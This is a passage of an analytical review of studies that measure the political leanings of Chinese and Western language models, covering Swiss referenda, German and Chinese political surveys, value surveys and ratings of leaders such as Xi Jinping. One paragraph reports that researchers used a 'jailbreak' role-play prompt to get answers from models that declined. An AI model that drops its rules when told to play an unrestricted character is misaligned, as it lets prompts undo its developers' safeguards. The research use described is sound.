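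Five of the eight models agreed most with The Centre, so the positive sign does not mean that the models voted with the right. A model would have a correlation of about +0.54 if it agreed most with The Centre, then in turn with the FDP (the economic liberals), the Green Liberals, the Swiss People's Party, the Social Democrats and the Greens, even though it had little in common with the parties at either end. Between the two instruments, agreement fell by 37 percentage points for the Social Democrats and 33 for the Greens, but by only 6 for the FDP. With six parties, a single model's correlation has to reach nearly 0.9 to be significant, and none did so on the referenda.

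### Why the models moved to the centre

Barmettler prefers the explanation that models endorse progressive principles in the abstract but become cautious once a proposal has drawbacks. Left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that rejects more proposals will agree with them less often, even if it has no objection to left-wing policies as such. Grok and Mistral fit this explanation. Grok rejected 91 per cent of the proposals where a yes was the progressive vote and 94 per cent of those where it was the conservative vote, and Mistral's two rejection rates were similarly close. The Chinese models fit it less well. DeepSeek approved 54 per cent of the proposals and Qwen 45 per cent, close to the 46 per cent that Swiss voters accepted, so general caution can't explain their shift.

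The contrast between abstract and concrete is also less clear than the preprint's title suggests. One Smartvote question asks about a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, which is about as specific as a ballot proposal. The Smartvote prompts also included arguments for and against, while the referendum summaries did not. Barmettler uses this difference to rule out the idea that balanced information pushed the models to the centre. It counts equally against the idea that they moved because they were shown the trade-offs. When he added the arguments to the referendum prompts, most models hardly changed their votes.

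The change from four possible answers to two is another candidate. Barmettler argues that it could lower agreement overall but could not reverse the order of the parties. In general it could. His Smartvote score is

agreement = 100 × (1 − average squared difference / 100²)

A model that always answers "rather yes" (75) therefore scores 75 per cent agreement with a party that always answers "rather no" (25), but only 69 per cent with a party that answers "yes" to half of the questions and "no" to the other half. If all these answers are reduced to yes or no, the figures become 0 and 50, and the order reverses. In this study, however, the effect probably works in the other direction. The four-point scale gives higher agreement scores to parties with moderate answers, so the change should have hurt The Centre more than the left, but the left lost far more.

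The more serious problem is that the models may be recalling the results. Their training data must contain news reports on many of these referenda, and GPT-5.4 disagreed with the Swiss electorate on only one proposal out of 48. Barmettler found no significant drop in matches on votes held after a model's release, but for Llama and Command A this comparison uses only eight later votes each. He adds that memory could not explain the shift between parties, because knowing the result doesn't determine which party's recommendation a vote matches. This is doubtful. In a system built on compromise, a centre party will usually be on the winning side more often than the parties at either end, so a model that simply recalled the results would look centrist.

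DeepSeek V3.2 matched the popular result on only 70 per cent of its votes but The Centre's recommendation on 88 per cent, so recall of the results does not explain its centrism well. It also voted with the Swiss government's recommendation 89 per cent of the time, the highest rate in a range across the models that starts at 48. Barmettler interprets this as centrism and not deference to authority, since its rates of agreement with the government and The Centre are nearly the same. But The Centre is a governing party, and the two explanations predict almost the same votes. Testing which of the two DeepSeek follows would require proposals on which the government and The Centre disagreed.

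Smartvote compared candidates' answers to its questionnaire with their votes in parliament from 2019 to 2023 and found that they mostly matched. For the eight language models, position on the Smartvote map did not predict whether a model's referendum votes were closer to the left or the right (correlation -0.25, p = 0.55). However, with only eight models in nearly the same place on the map, a relationship would have been hard to detect.

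The shift should be tested outside Switzerland, and suitable material exists. In *Uncovering political bias in large language models*, Poole, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) have models vote on real parliamentary motions and compare the results with how the parties voted. Their collection has 2,701 motions from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain, far more than the 48 Swiss referenda.

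### American survey questions

The Swiss preprint does not specify how many Chinese models it tested. *Beyond Partisan Leaning* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) covers 43 models, of which 17 are Chinese, 19 are American, five are from the French company Mistral and two are from the United Arab Emirates. The Chinese models come from eight developers, including Tencent, Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek. All 43 models date from April 2023 to September 2024, so they are several generations old. The questions come mostly from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters, with one on abortion from the Pew Research Center. The prompts also specify a United States setting.

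Peng and colleagues asked each question ten times. If a model gave no usable answer, they tried again with a "jailbreak", a prompt that told it to play a character free of its usual rules. On the divisive topics (presidential candidates, immigration, abortion, and which party handles an issue better) they classified each answer as pro-Democrat, pro-Republican or neutral. Their score multiplies the direction of the answers by their consistency:

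bias = (D − R) / N × (1 − H / log₂ 3)

D and R are the numbers of Democratic and Republican answers, and N is the total. H is the entropy of the answers, which measures how evenly they spread over the three categories. It is 0 when all answers fall into one category and log₂ 3, about 1.58, when each category gets a third. A model with eight Democratic answers, one Republican and one neutral has a direction of 0.7, an entropy of 0.92 and a bias of 0.29. Peng and colleagues call anything from 0 to 0.4 centre-left, so this model would count as moderate although it chose the Democratic side four times out of five. A score near zero can also come from neutral answers, random ones, or firm views that favour different parties on different issues.

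The 41 models with a usable score averaged 0.23. Chinese models appear near both ends of the ranking. InternLM2.5-20B, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, scored 1.00, tied with Claude 3 Sonnet as the most Democratic, while Zhipu's GLM-4-9B had the third-lowest score at -0.33. Google's models also varied widely, with Gemini 1.5 Pro at 0.80 and Gemma 2 27B at -0.39. No model scored below -0.4.

Peng and colleagues combined China with the Middle East in their regional analysis. Seven of the 13 classified models in this group were centre-left. Of the 16 American models, seven were centre-right, six centre-left and three left-leaning, and the five European models were spread over all three classes. The differences between regions were not significant, so these counts do not show that American models are more conservative. The counts add up to 34 models, not 41, probably because the analysis kept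 only models that also had usable answers on the less divisive topics.

The study does report a regional difference on climate change, discrimination, foreign policy, misinformation and the country's most important problems. Of the four clusters it sorted the models into, one showed little concern about climate change and foreign policy, and models from China and the Middle East were more likely than American ones to be in it. The statistics behind this are hard to believe. One coefficient is -71.88, a value that usually appears when a category is empty for one of the groups and the calculation breaks down. Another is only -0.37 but has a p-value below 0.001, which would require several times the precision that 34 models can provide. The finding may be right, but these figures don't establish it.

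### The Wahl-O-Mat and the size of the model

Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, gave the Wahl-O-Mat for the German election of February 2025 to seven downloadable models in German and English, and calculated how much each model agreed with each party. To score a model, they gave the parties seats in an imaginary parliament in proportion to that agreement, spaced the parties evenly from -1 (Die Linke, on the left) to +1 (the AfD, on the right), and averaged the positions of the seats. All seven models leaned left.

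The 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 (parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up a model) was the only Chinese model tested and had the median score. Its left lean, recalculated from the published agreement figures, was about 15 per cent in German and 11 per cent in English, while most of the other models leaned further left in English than in German. Exler and colleagues compare it with s1, an American model of the same size that was 1.8 points further left on average, and conclude that origin has no measurable influence. The comparison is weaker than it seems because both models have a Chinese base. American researchers made s1 by further training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, and DeepSeek made this version of R1 from the same model family. Only one of the 38 statements, on European tariffs on Chinese electric cars, concerns China.

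The paper's main result is that larger models lean further left. The average score was 9 per cent for the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, 14 per cent for the two with 32 billion, and 22 per cent for the two with 70 billion. Peng and colleagues found no effect of size among their downloadable models, which ranged from 2 to 176 billion parameters, and suggested that developers' choices in post-training matter more.

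Both results have weaknesses. In the German study, the effect of size is hard to separate from that of the developer because both of the largest models are Meta's. The average for the smallest models is low partly because Mistral 7B answered "neutral" to all but three statements in English. Peng and colleagues compare models from many developers and reduce each score to one of three classes, which would make a modest effect of size hard to see.

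Comparisons within one family avoid most of these problems. From the smaller to the larger model, the lean rises from about 11 to 19 per cent in Llama 2 and from about 13 to 24 per cent in Llama 3, again recalculated from the published figures. More definite answers can't fully explain the rise, because neither Llama 3 model gave any neutral answers in English, yet the English score still nearly doubled. The lean that Debevc and colleagues found in the larger Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models is consistent with this. Size therefore probably matters within a family, Chinese or Western, but the differences between developers are large enough to hide its effect in a mixed sample. Comparing a small Chinese model with a large American one could then make a difference in size look like a difference between countries.

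## Value surveys in English and Chinese, and what left and right mean in China

International value surveys put the same questions to people in many countries, so researchers can compare Chinese and Western models with both Chinese and American respondents, whereas election questionnaires compare models with the politicians of one country. The best known is the World Values Survey, which began in 1981 and covers subjects such as religion, family, migration and politics. According to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), the survey's latest wave has data from 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 people in each, and the questionnaire is available in more than 50 languages.

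### Four models in three languages

*Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, a preliminary draft by Han and Liu, gave 260 items from this survey to two American models (GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 4 Maverick) and two Chinese ones (Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-V3). It used the survey's own wording from the United States version in English, the Taiwan version in traditional Chinese and the mainland version in simplified Chinese, and asked each model every question in each version 300 times. The models gave about 280,000 answers in English and another 280,000 in traditional Chinese, but only about 240,000 in simplified Chinese, because the survey had left some sensitive questions out of its mainland version. At 1,200 answers per question, that is about 33 fewer questions. The simplified Chinese results therefore omit some of the subjects on which Chinese and Western models seem most likely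 to disagree.

Han and Liu compare whole distributions of answers, because two distributions can have the same average and still differ. A model that always answers 5 on a ten-point scale has the same average as one that answers 1 half of the time and 9 the other half. Their measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the distributions of a model's answers in two languages, and M is the average of the two, then

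JSD = ½ × KL(P, M) + ½ × KL(Q, M)

KL(P, M) = Σ pₖ × log(pₖ / mₖ)

Here pₖ and mₖ are the shares of answer k in P and M. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no answer in common.

For all four models, the divergence was close to zero on most questions and much larger on a minority. English differed more from either form of Chinese than the two forms differed from each other. Han and Liu then mapped the twelve combinations of model and language, placing those with similar answer shares close together. The English combinations lie apart from the Chinese ones, so a Chinese and an American model answering in English generally resemble each other more than either resembles itself in Chinese. Han and Liu publish these distances only as charts, without averages, so there is no figure for how much more the language matters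 than the model.

The divergence is also hard to interpret politically. If a model agrees with a statement 80 per cent of the time in English and 60 per cent of the time in Chinese, the divergence is only about 0.03. If it always answers 5 in English and 6 in Chinese, the divergence reaches its maximum of 1, because the measure ignores the order of the answers. Models often repeat the same answer, so some large values may come from a one-point difference on the scale, and some values near zero may correspond to a considerable shift.

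Translation could explain part of the clustering. All four models received the same Chinese wording, and if a Chinese phrase is slightly stronger than its English equivalent, all four will shift together even though their political leaning hasn't changed. A shift between languages also doesn't have to move a model to the other side of the political spectrum. In Levy Yeyati and colleagues' Political Compass results, all fifteen combinations of model and language were on the economic left and fourteen were libertarian. The effect of language has a clearer political direction on questions about China. Every commercial model in *Model Audit* answered more favourably about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, perhaps because of state media in the training text.

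Han and Liu don't group the questions by subject, such as authority, democracy, nation or family, so their results can't show which subjects divide the models. They name only the questions with the least and the most disagreement. The first asks which problems Amnesty International deals with, which is a matter of fact, and the second asks whether free elections are an essential characteristic of democracy. The contrast is partly an artefact, because Han and Liu measure disagreement in raw points, and the elections question has a ten-point scale while the Amnesty question has three options. But "democracy" does have more than one meaning. In *Echoes of Power* (2025), ChatGPT answered that China is not a democracy because it has no competitive multiparty elections. DeepSeek called China a "whole-process people's democracy", the official term, which gives priority to collective interests and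 stability. Han and Liu don't say whether the two Chinese models were the ones that rated elections as less essential.

To place all the answers on one scale from liberal to conservative, Han and Liu use an item response model:

probability of answer k or higher = 1 / (1 + e^(−aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼₖ)))

Here θᵢ is the respondent's position, with higher values more conservative. The value bⱼₖ is the position at which a respondent has a 50% chance of giving answer k or higher to question j. The value aⱼ measures how sharply the question separates liberals from conservatives, so a question that hardly separates them has little effect on the estimate of θᵢ.

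Han and Liu also showed the models short texts that argued for a liberal or a conservative view before asking the questions. The conservative texts moved all four models most in English and had little effect in simplified Chinese. The liberal texts had their largest effect in simplified Chinese and very little effect in English. This may be because the models start out more liberal in English and so have less room to move in that direction. The Chinese and American models reacted similarly.

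Han and Liu placed the models and about 6,800 people from the United States, Taiwan and mainland China on a common scale. In every language, the models are fairly close to one another and clearly separate from the people. This is a reason not to use models in place of survey respondents, but it doesn't show whether a Chinese model is any closer to Chinese people than an American one is.

### Chinese and American respondents

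*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models with people from both countries. It used 19 World Values Survey questions on whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia or terrorism can be justified, with answers from 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American people. It also used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2, which has 36 statements about care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers standardised each respondent's ratings and computed the cosine similarity between every model and every person. For standardised ratings, this equals the correlation, so it is high when a model and a person rank the actions similarly, even if one is more lenient overall.

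All the models were closer to the American respondents than to the Chinese ones. On the World Values Survey, their similarity to the Americans was about 0.30 higher, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. On the moral questionnaire, the gap was about 0.18, and a model's origin made no significant difference.

Haslett and colleagues also gave every model the questionnaires in both languages. In each language, they told the model that it was Chinese, that it was American, or nothing about its nationality. On the World Values Survey, similarity between model and respondent rose by 0.042 when the language matched the respondent's country, by 0.038 when the assigned nationality matched, and by only 0.008 when the model's origin matched. The effect of language was therefore about five times as large as that of origin, which supports Han and Liu's main finding.

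Haslett and colleagues describe the effects of language and nationality as slight. Each effect is slight on its own, but they add up, because each moves a model closer to one group and further from the other. By a rough calculation from the published coefficients, switching from an English questionnaire and an American identity to a Chinese questionnaire and a Chinese identity would narrow the gap by about 0.16, or half its average size, leaving the models still closer to the Americans.

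Questions about sex and punishment contribute most to the gap on the World Values Survey, though no single question accounts for more than about a tenth of it. The models and the Americans rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than the Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment as less justifiable. The Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than the American models did. On the moral questionnaire, the statements about care account for about a third of the gap, since the models and the Americans rated them much higher than the Chinese respondents did. Without the statements about authority and loyalty, the models would have looked even more American.

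The moral questionnaire provides the weaker of the two comparisons. On average, individual Americans were slightly more similar to the mean Chinese answers than individual Chinese people were, so a high similarity to Americans doesn't necessarily indicate American values. However, each model leaned towards the Americans by much more than this difference, and the World Values Survey doesn't have this problem.

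These results concern private morality far more than politics. The World Values Survey has no answers from mainland China to some of its questions about political systems, so it can't show whether Chinese models resemble Chinese people in their views of one-party rule.

### How political views line up in China

Nationally representative surveys have such gaps because of official oversight, which an independent website can avoid. *China's Ideological Spectrum* (2018), by Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu, uses answers from the zuobiao ("coordinates") survey, also known as the Chinese Political Compass. Students and researchers at Peking University set up the survey in 2007, with 50 statements on disputed questions in Chinese politics and the same four answer options as the Political Compass. Between 2012 and 2014, 460,532 people completed it. Most were young men, and 21 per cent came from Beijing,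 so Pan and Xu drew a sample of 10,000 that matched China's urban population by province, age and sex.

They sorted the statements into seven groups: political institutions, individual freedom, the market economy, capital and labour, economic sovereignty, nationalism and traditionalism. They then assumed that one underlying attitude drives all the answers within a group, and that the same attitude may drive several groups. There are 877 ways to combine seven groups, and Pan and Xu tested all of them against the data. The best acceptable model has three dimensions:

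- The political dimension combines institutions and individual freedom. People who want multiparty elections also tend to want the state to stay out of private life.
- The economic and social dimension combines the three economic groups with traditionalism. People who favour markets tend to accept sexual freedom, while those who favour state intervention tend to value Confucian teaching.
- Nationalism forms a dimension of its own, which covers territorial unity and suspicion of the West.

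The three dimensions are strongly correlated. The model puts the correlations at 0.94 to 0.99, but Pan and Xu suspect that these are too high, and a simpler calculation gave 0.69 to 0.75. A model with one dimension fits almost as well, with an error measure of 0.0754 compared with 0.0742 for three. An earlier version of the work reported "one dominant, coherent ideological spectrum". It runs from political liberalism, free markets, permissive social views and little nationalism at one end to support for authoritarian rule, state intervention, traditional values and strong nationalism at the other.

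People often depart from this pattern. The strongest single dimension explains 19 per cent of the variation in answers. Knowing a respondent's position on it makes it possible to predict correctly whether they agreed or disagreed in 69 per cent of their answers, compared with 61 per cent from the average answers alone. A similar calculation for American voters reached 79 per cent. Stanford SCCEI's summary, *Is there a Political “Left” or “Right” in China?*, adds that the clustering is stable over time. The respondents volunteered, as ChinaFile's *China’s Leftists Are Embracing Confucius. Why?* points out, so the data are less informative about how many people hold each set of views.

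"Left" and "right" also have a different history in China. Mao's Anti-Rightist Movement of the late 1950s targeted people suspected of liberal sympathies, and the leftists who later opposed market reform included senior party leaders. "Right" can therefore refer to critics of one-party rule, and "left" to its defenders.

### One respondent on two charts

Mrs Chen, an invented respondent, illustrates how the Political Compass would score someone whose views fit this pattern. She is 58, lives in Henan, a province that leans conservative in Pan and Xu's data, and lost her job when the government privatised a state factory. The table lists some of her views, adapted from statements in the Chinese survey, and which way similar answers on the Political Compass would move her score.

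| Mrs Chen's view | Chinese spectrum | Political Compass |
|---|---|---|
| Western multiparty systems do not suit China | Conservative end | Authoritarian |
| The government should intervene when pork is too expensive | Conservative end | Left |
| The state should control vital industries | Conservative end | Left |
| Sex belongs within marriage | Conservative end | Authoritarian |
| National unity is society's highest interest | Conservative end | Authoritarian, but few statements address it |

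All five views fall on the same side of the Chinese spectrum, where the combination is not unusual. The Political Compass splits them between two axes. Suppose she answers every statement strongly, choosing the left-wing side on 14 of the 18 economic statements and the authoritarian side on 29 of the 43 social ones. With the average weights that Debevc and colleagues recovered, she scores about -5.6 on the economic axis and +3.6 on the social axis. A Western reader would see a socialist with the social views of a religious conservative, which can look contradictory. The chart would also show little about her nationalism, which Pan and Xu treat as a separate dimension.

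A typical respondent at the other end of the Chinese spectrum would be economically right-wing and libertarian. The main Chinese division therefore runs diagonally across the Political Compass, from the left-authoritarian corner to the right-libertarian one. Almost all the models in the earlier comparisons, including the Chinese ones, are off this diagonal, in the left-libertarian corner. They combine left-wing economics with permissive social views, which tend not to go together in Pan and Xu's data. A Chinese liberal might find DeepSeek's economics too socialist, and Mrs Chen would probably find its views on sex too permissive.

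A Chinese model's left-wing economic score could reflect the Chinese tradition of support for state ownership, or the kind of progressive politics common on the Western left. If the Chinese tradition were the main influence, the models would probably give more traditional answers on the social axis too. Their permissive answers fit the second explanation better, although post-training could affect economic and social answers separately.

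The same difficulty affects Han and Liu's experiment with persuasive texts. Their conservative text on well-being praises both strong families and economic freedom. In the United States these views often go together, but in Pan and Xu's data people who support traditional values tend to support state intervention. The conservative texts may therefore have had a weak effect in simplified Chinese partly because they combined views that don't usually go together in China.

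### Tests written for Chinese respondents

The obvious remedy is to give models the Chinese survey. If a model's views on elections, markets, tradition and nationalism went together in the same way as they do among Chinese respondents, this would be much better evidence of a Chinese political outlook than its position on a Western political chart. No known study has systematically given this survey, or another political test written for Chinese respondents, to both Chinese and Western models.

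Chinese developers do test their models' knowledge with questions written in China. China Media Project's *How AI Is Tested for Loyalty* (2025) describes C-Eval, a benchmark of questions specific to "a Chinese context", on which several developers claim scores in the 80s or 90s. These questions have correct answers, so a high score shows that a model can give the answers its examiners expect, but reveals little about its attitudes.

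The closest attempt is Yu's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, a small test published in the newsletter ChinaTalk in 2024. It uses seven statements from a questionnaire on Chinese political attitudes by MacroPolo, an American research group. Their subjects include land ownership, the sale of failing state enterprises, better medical care for the rich and punishment for mocking national leaders. The statement that individuals should be able to own, buy and sell land nearly matches one in the zuobiao survey. Yu put the statements in English and Chinese to Alibaba's Qianwen (now Qwen), Baichuan, DeepSeek and Yi. She tested the first three both on their Chinese platforms and on Hugging Face, an American site where developers publish open models, and Yi only on Hugging Face.

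Qianwen's and Baichuan's answers varied with the platform and the language. On Hugging Face, Qianwen's answer defended mockery of leaders as free speech. On the Chinese platform, its answer was that this depends on the type of government and that free speech is not a universal standard. Baichuan agreed in English that the rich are entitled to better medical care if they pay for it, but disagreed in Chinese. Both models were most likely to give liberal, pro-market answers in English and on Hugging Face. DeepSeek's answers supported official positions on both platforms, while Yi's were mostly liberal.

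These results suggest that both the language and the hosted service affect the answers, but they are only examples. Yu gives no counts, and Qianwen and Baichuan sometimes reversed their answers when she repeated a question in the same language, so some of the differences between platforms may be chance. The instructions also told the models to consider only facts and judge whether they supported each statement. When DeepSeek rejected private land ownership, it correctly explained that Chinese law doesn't allow it, so its answer may not reflect a political preference.

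Yu suggests that differences in training data or keyword filters may be the cause. Filters are a poor explanation for a reasoned answer in favour of the government, because Yu says they force the user to restart the conversation. Additional training of the hosted version, or hidden instructions to it, would be more plausible.

*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a newer comparison, gives a different result for DeepSeek. It put 100 questions on sensitive Chinese subjects to DeepSeek-R1 and several comparison models. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed consistently from those of the other models, but the answers from the version hosted on Amazon's cloud service did not. On 100 sensitive American questions, neither version stood out. Most of the comparison models were Western, so the study measures distance from Western answers. If the comparison models had been Chinese,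 the Amazon version might have looked like the unusual one.

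## Authoritarianism scales, ratings of leaders and descriptions of political figures

The general tests consist mostly of statements about policy and private morals, so they reveal little about how a model evaluates people in power. Other researchers have asked models about obedience and strong leadership, about named presidents and prime ministers, or for descriptions of political figures. The Chinese and Western models begin to differ on the questions that involve China's leaders and their critics.

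### Obedience, approval and role models

In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2025) applied three instruments to eight models in English and Mandarin. Two of the models are Chinese (DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-235B), five are American, and one (Ministral-8B) is French. The answers date from May 2025.

The first instrument is the F-scale, which Theodor Adorno and three co-authors published in 1950 to measure authoritarian tendencies in people. It has 30 statements, such as "An insult to our honor should always be punished". The model rates its agreement from 1 to 6, with no neutral option, and its score is the average rating. Some statements are about leaders and obedience, but others are about sex, superstition or willpower. Because the scale covers general attitudes, a model could reject most of the statements and still defend one-party rule in China.

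The second instrument measures approval of current leaders. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted 39 questions from American and European opinion polls and asked them about the leaders of 197 countries. The questions cover matters such as the leader's handling of the economy, honesty and judgement in a crisis. Each answer x runs from 1 (strongly disapprove) to 4 (strongly approve), and the researchers convert it to a scale from -1 to 1:

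s = (x − 2.5) / 1.5

A leader's FavScore is the average of the 39 converted answers. A leader who gets "approve" on every question scores 0.33, and changing one answer from "disapprove" to "approve" raises the score by about 0.017.

The researchers then compare the average scores of democratic and authoritarian leaders, using country classifications from V-Dem, a research institute that grades political systems. The authoritarian group includes Narendra Modi and Volodymyr Zelenskyy as well as Xi Jinping and Kim Jong Un, because V-Dem classifies India and Ukraine as electoral autocracies.

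The questions in the third instrument don't mention politics. They take the form "Who are some Cuban role models?" and cover 222 nationalities. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged which of the people the models named were politicians, and whether each politician was democratic or authoritarian. Two people checked 100 of these judgements, and each disagreed with four.

In the table, the leader gap is the average FavScore of democratic leaders minus that of authoritarian leaders. The last two columns show the percentage of authoritarian figures among the politicians that a model named as role models. The leader gaps and the two rows of averages are new calculations from the published scores.

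| Model | F-scale, English | F-scale, Mandarin | Leader gap, English | Leader gap, Mandarin | Role models, English | Role models, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.59 | 3.01 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 33 | 43 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.65 | 2.90 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 35 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 2.37 | 2.83 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 34 | 45 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.89 | 2.17 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 36 | 43 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.79 | 3.86 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 37 | 45 |
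| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.03 | 2.26 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 35 | 41 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 2.73 | 2.88 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 35 | 39 |
| Ministral-8B | 2.04 | 2.98 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 43 | 38 |
| Mean of 2 Chinese models | 2.62 | 2.96 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 34 | 42 |
| Mean of 6 Western models | 2.31 | 2.83 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 37 | 42 |

On the F-scale, the Chinese models scored about 0.3 points higher than the Western ones in English and about 0.1 higher in Mandarin. These gaps are small compared with the differences among the American models. Llama 4 and Grok 3 both scored higher in English than either Chinese model, and only Llama 4 in Mandarin scored above the midpoint of 3.5. The authority scores on SapplyValues also showed no clear difference between the Chinese and Western models.

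The ratings of leaders are more surprising, because in English the Chinese models preferred democratic leaders at least as strongly as the Western models did. Their average gap of 0.19 is equivalent to changing about 11 of the 39 answers from "disapprove" to "approve". In Mandarin the average gap fell to 0.08 for the Chinese models and 0.12 for the Western ones, but the Western figure depends heavily on Grok, which gave no usable answer to 68 per cent of the Mandarin questions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also warn against relying on Claude, because it failed to answer about a third of the questions in both languages. Without these two models, the Western average in Mandarin is 0.09, almost the same as the Chinese average.

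The choice of role models doesn't separate the Chinese models from the Western ones either. DeepSeek named the smallest share of authoritarian politicians of any model in English. In Mandarin, though, politicians made up about half of the role models named by the Chinese models and 44 per cent of those named by the Western models.

### What changes in Mandarin

All eight models had higher F-scale scores in Mandarin than in English, and seven named a larger share of authoritarian role models. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that the democratic leaning weakens in Mandarin and sometimes reverses. Only Llama 4's results show a reversal, and only on two of the three instruments. In Mandarin, its F-scale score was above the midpoint, and 45.3 per cent of the politicians it named as role models were authoritarian, while 44.4 per cent were democratic. On the third instrument, the ratings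 of leaders, every model rated democratic leaders higher than authoritarian ones in both languages.

The F-scale shift was statistically significant for GPT-4o, Claude, Llama 4 and Ministral, but not for DeepSeek (p = 0.06) or Qwen3 (p = 0.38). One table in the paper swaps the significance results for Llama 4 and Grok, as the p-values show. With so few statements, the test could easily miss a modest shift. Even so, there is no sign that language affects the Chinese models more than the Western ones, since their scores rose by 0.3 points on average, compared with 0.5 for the Western models.

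Part of the shift may occur because models agree more readily in Mandarin. The F-scale score is an average of agreement, and no statements are reverse-scored, so a model that agrees more readily with statements regardless of their content will look more authoritarian. The ratings of leaders are consistent with this explanation. All eight models rated authoritarian leaders higher in Mandarin, but six also rated democratic leaders higher. Ministral's average rose from -0.21 to 0.28 for authoritarian leaders and from -0.02 to 0.31 for democratic leaders.

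This explanation doesn't fit DeepSeek's ratings of leaders, because its average for authoritarian leaders rose from 0.02 to 0.15 while its average for democratic leaders stayed at 0.20. Qwen3's averages rose for both groups, but more for authoritarian leaders. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest that state-aligned text in Chinese or effects of translation may be responsible, but they can't tell which from their data.

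The role-model results depend on how the models interpreted the term. In a follow-up on 20 countries, the researchers defined a role model as a positive example, and DeepSeek's share of authoritarian politicians fell from 33 to 19 per cent in English and from 63 to 35 per cent in Mandarin. When they asked for famous people instead, the share was about 70 per cent in both languages. DeepSeek had probably treated "role model" partly as a synonym for "important person", and in a country that has never had free elections, most important politicians count as authoritarian. Llama 4's share in Mandarin stayed near two-thirds even with the definition.

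These results don't show how the models regard China's own government. Xi is one of 197 leaders, so even an extreme rating of him would hardly change the average for the authoritarian group. DeepSeek gave no usable answer to 13 per cent of the Mandarin questions about leaders, with these failures split almost evenly between democratic and authoritarian leaders. The 39 questions about Xi make up only 0.5 per cent of the total, so DeepSeek could have refused all of them and the split would still have been almost even.

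### How four models rate Xi Jinping

Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025), in *Do language models favor their home countries?*, asked about far fewer leaders but reported results for each by name. They tested models from DeepSeek, OpenAI, xAI and Mistral from 3 to 5 March 2025. Each model received 72 questions in a single prompt and had to answer only with numbers from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable). The questions covered ten countries and international organisations and six leaders: Xi Jinping, Joe Biden, Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin, Volodymyr Zelenskyy and Emmanuel Macron. For each leader, they asked for a general opinion and separate ratings on the economy, human rights, the environment and other subjects.

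In English, all four models rated Macron, Biden and Zelenskyy favourably and Putin and Trump unfavourably. The three Western models also rated Xi unfavourably. DeepSeek rated him favourably on domestic policy and international relations and somewhat favourably on the environment, but slightly below neutral on human rights. It consistently rated Macron higher than Xi.

Among the countries and organisations whose ratings Chang and colleagues describe, all four models, including DeepSeek, rated Russia and China lowest. DeepSeek rated both countries higher than the Western models did, so the paper's summary that DeepSeek favours China is true only in comparison with those models. DeepSeek gave its highest ratings to Taiwan and Japan, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it simply repeats Beijing's foreign policy.

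The other developers' models showed no comparable preference. France's Mistral did not rate Macron higher than the other models did. Grok gave the lowest ratings on average but rated Zelenskyy very favourably, contrary to the views Elon Musk, xAI's owner, was expressing at the time. DeepSeek's preference was slight, and results from one Chinese model can't establish whether it is typical of Chinese models.

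Chang and colleagues also put the questions to DeepSeek and OpenAI's model in traditional and simplified Chinese. Ratings of Xi and China were higher in Chinese, and DeepSeek rated Xi particularly highly in simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. OpenAI's model showed a similar pattern but rated Xi much lower. Language can't explain all of the difference between DeepSeek and the Western models, because they rated Xi differently even in English. The language effect is also not entirely due to a model's Chinese origin, since an American model's answers changed with the language too.

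The researchers report that most of the differences are statistically significant, but they asked each model the same questions between 1,200 and 10,000 times, and with so many repetitions even a trivial difference will be significant. Using a single prompt may also have affected the ratings, because a model that rates Xi in the same reply as Biden and Macron can adjust the numbers to each other.

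Chang and colleagues also looked at the reasoning text that DeepSeek produces before its final answer. When they asked it to rate Xi and justify the rating, this text included a plan to acknowledge his role in China's development while "avoiding commentary on domestic policies". The final answer nevertheless included the statement "We resolutely support President Xi Jinping's leadership". Chang and colleagues interpret the reasoning as direct evidence of a rule imposed by the developer. It does show that DeepSeek treated the subject as sensitive, but a model can learn to write such sentences from training examples without any explicit rule, so the text is not reliable evidence of one.

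### Opinions of leaders and belief in false statements

A higher rating of Xi would matter more if it made a model more likely to agree with false claims about him. To test this, Chang and colleagues told DeepSeek and GPT-4o to hold a given opinion of a leader, on a favourability scale from 1 to 5, and then asked how far they agreed with false statements about that leader. They took 500 samples at each level. They used one flattering and one damaging statement per leader, both from fact-checking websites. The flattering statement about Xi was that Putin had knelt before him in Moscow, and the damaging one was that he was under house arrest during a military coup.

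Both models agreed more with the flattering statements when instructed to like the leader. DeepSeek generally agreed less with the damaging statements as the assigned opinion improved, but it rejected those about Xi and Macron whatever the assigned opinion. GPT-4o's agreement with the damaging statements hardly depended on the assigned opinion for any leader. Chang and colleagues conclude that models accept flattering falsehoods more readily than attacks, which would favour propaganda that glorifies a leader.

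The experiment is weak evidence that a model's own ratings are linked to its beliefs. If a researcher tells a model to admire Xi and it then accepts a flattering story about him, the model may only be keeping to the assigned role. A test of the link would have to assign no opinion and check whether the models that rate Xi higher also believe more flattering falsehoods about him.

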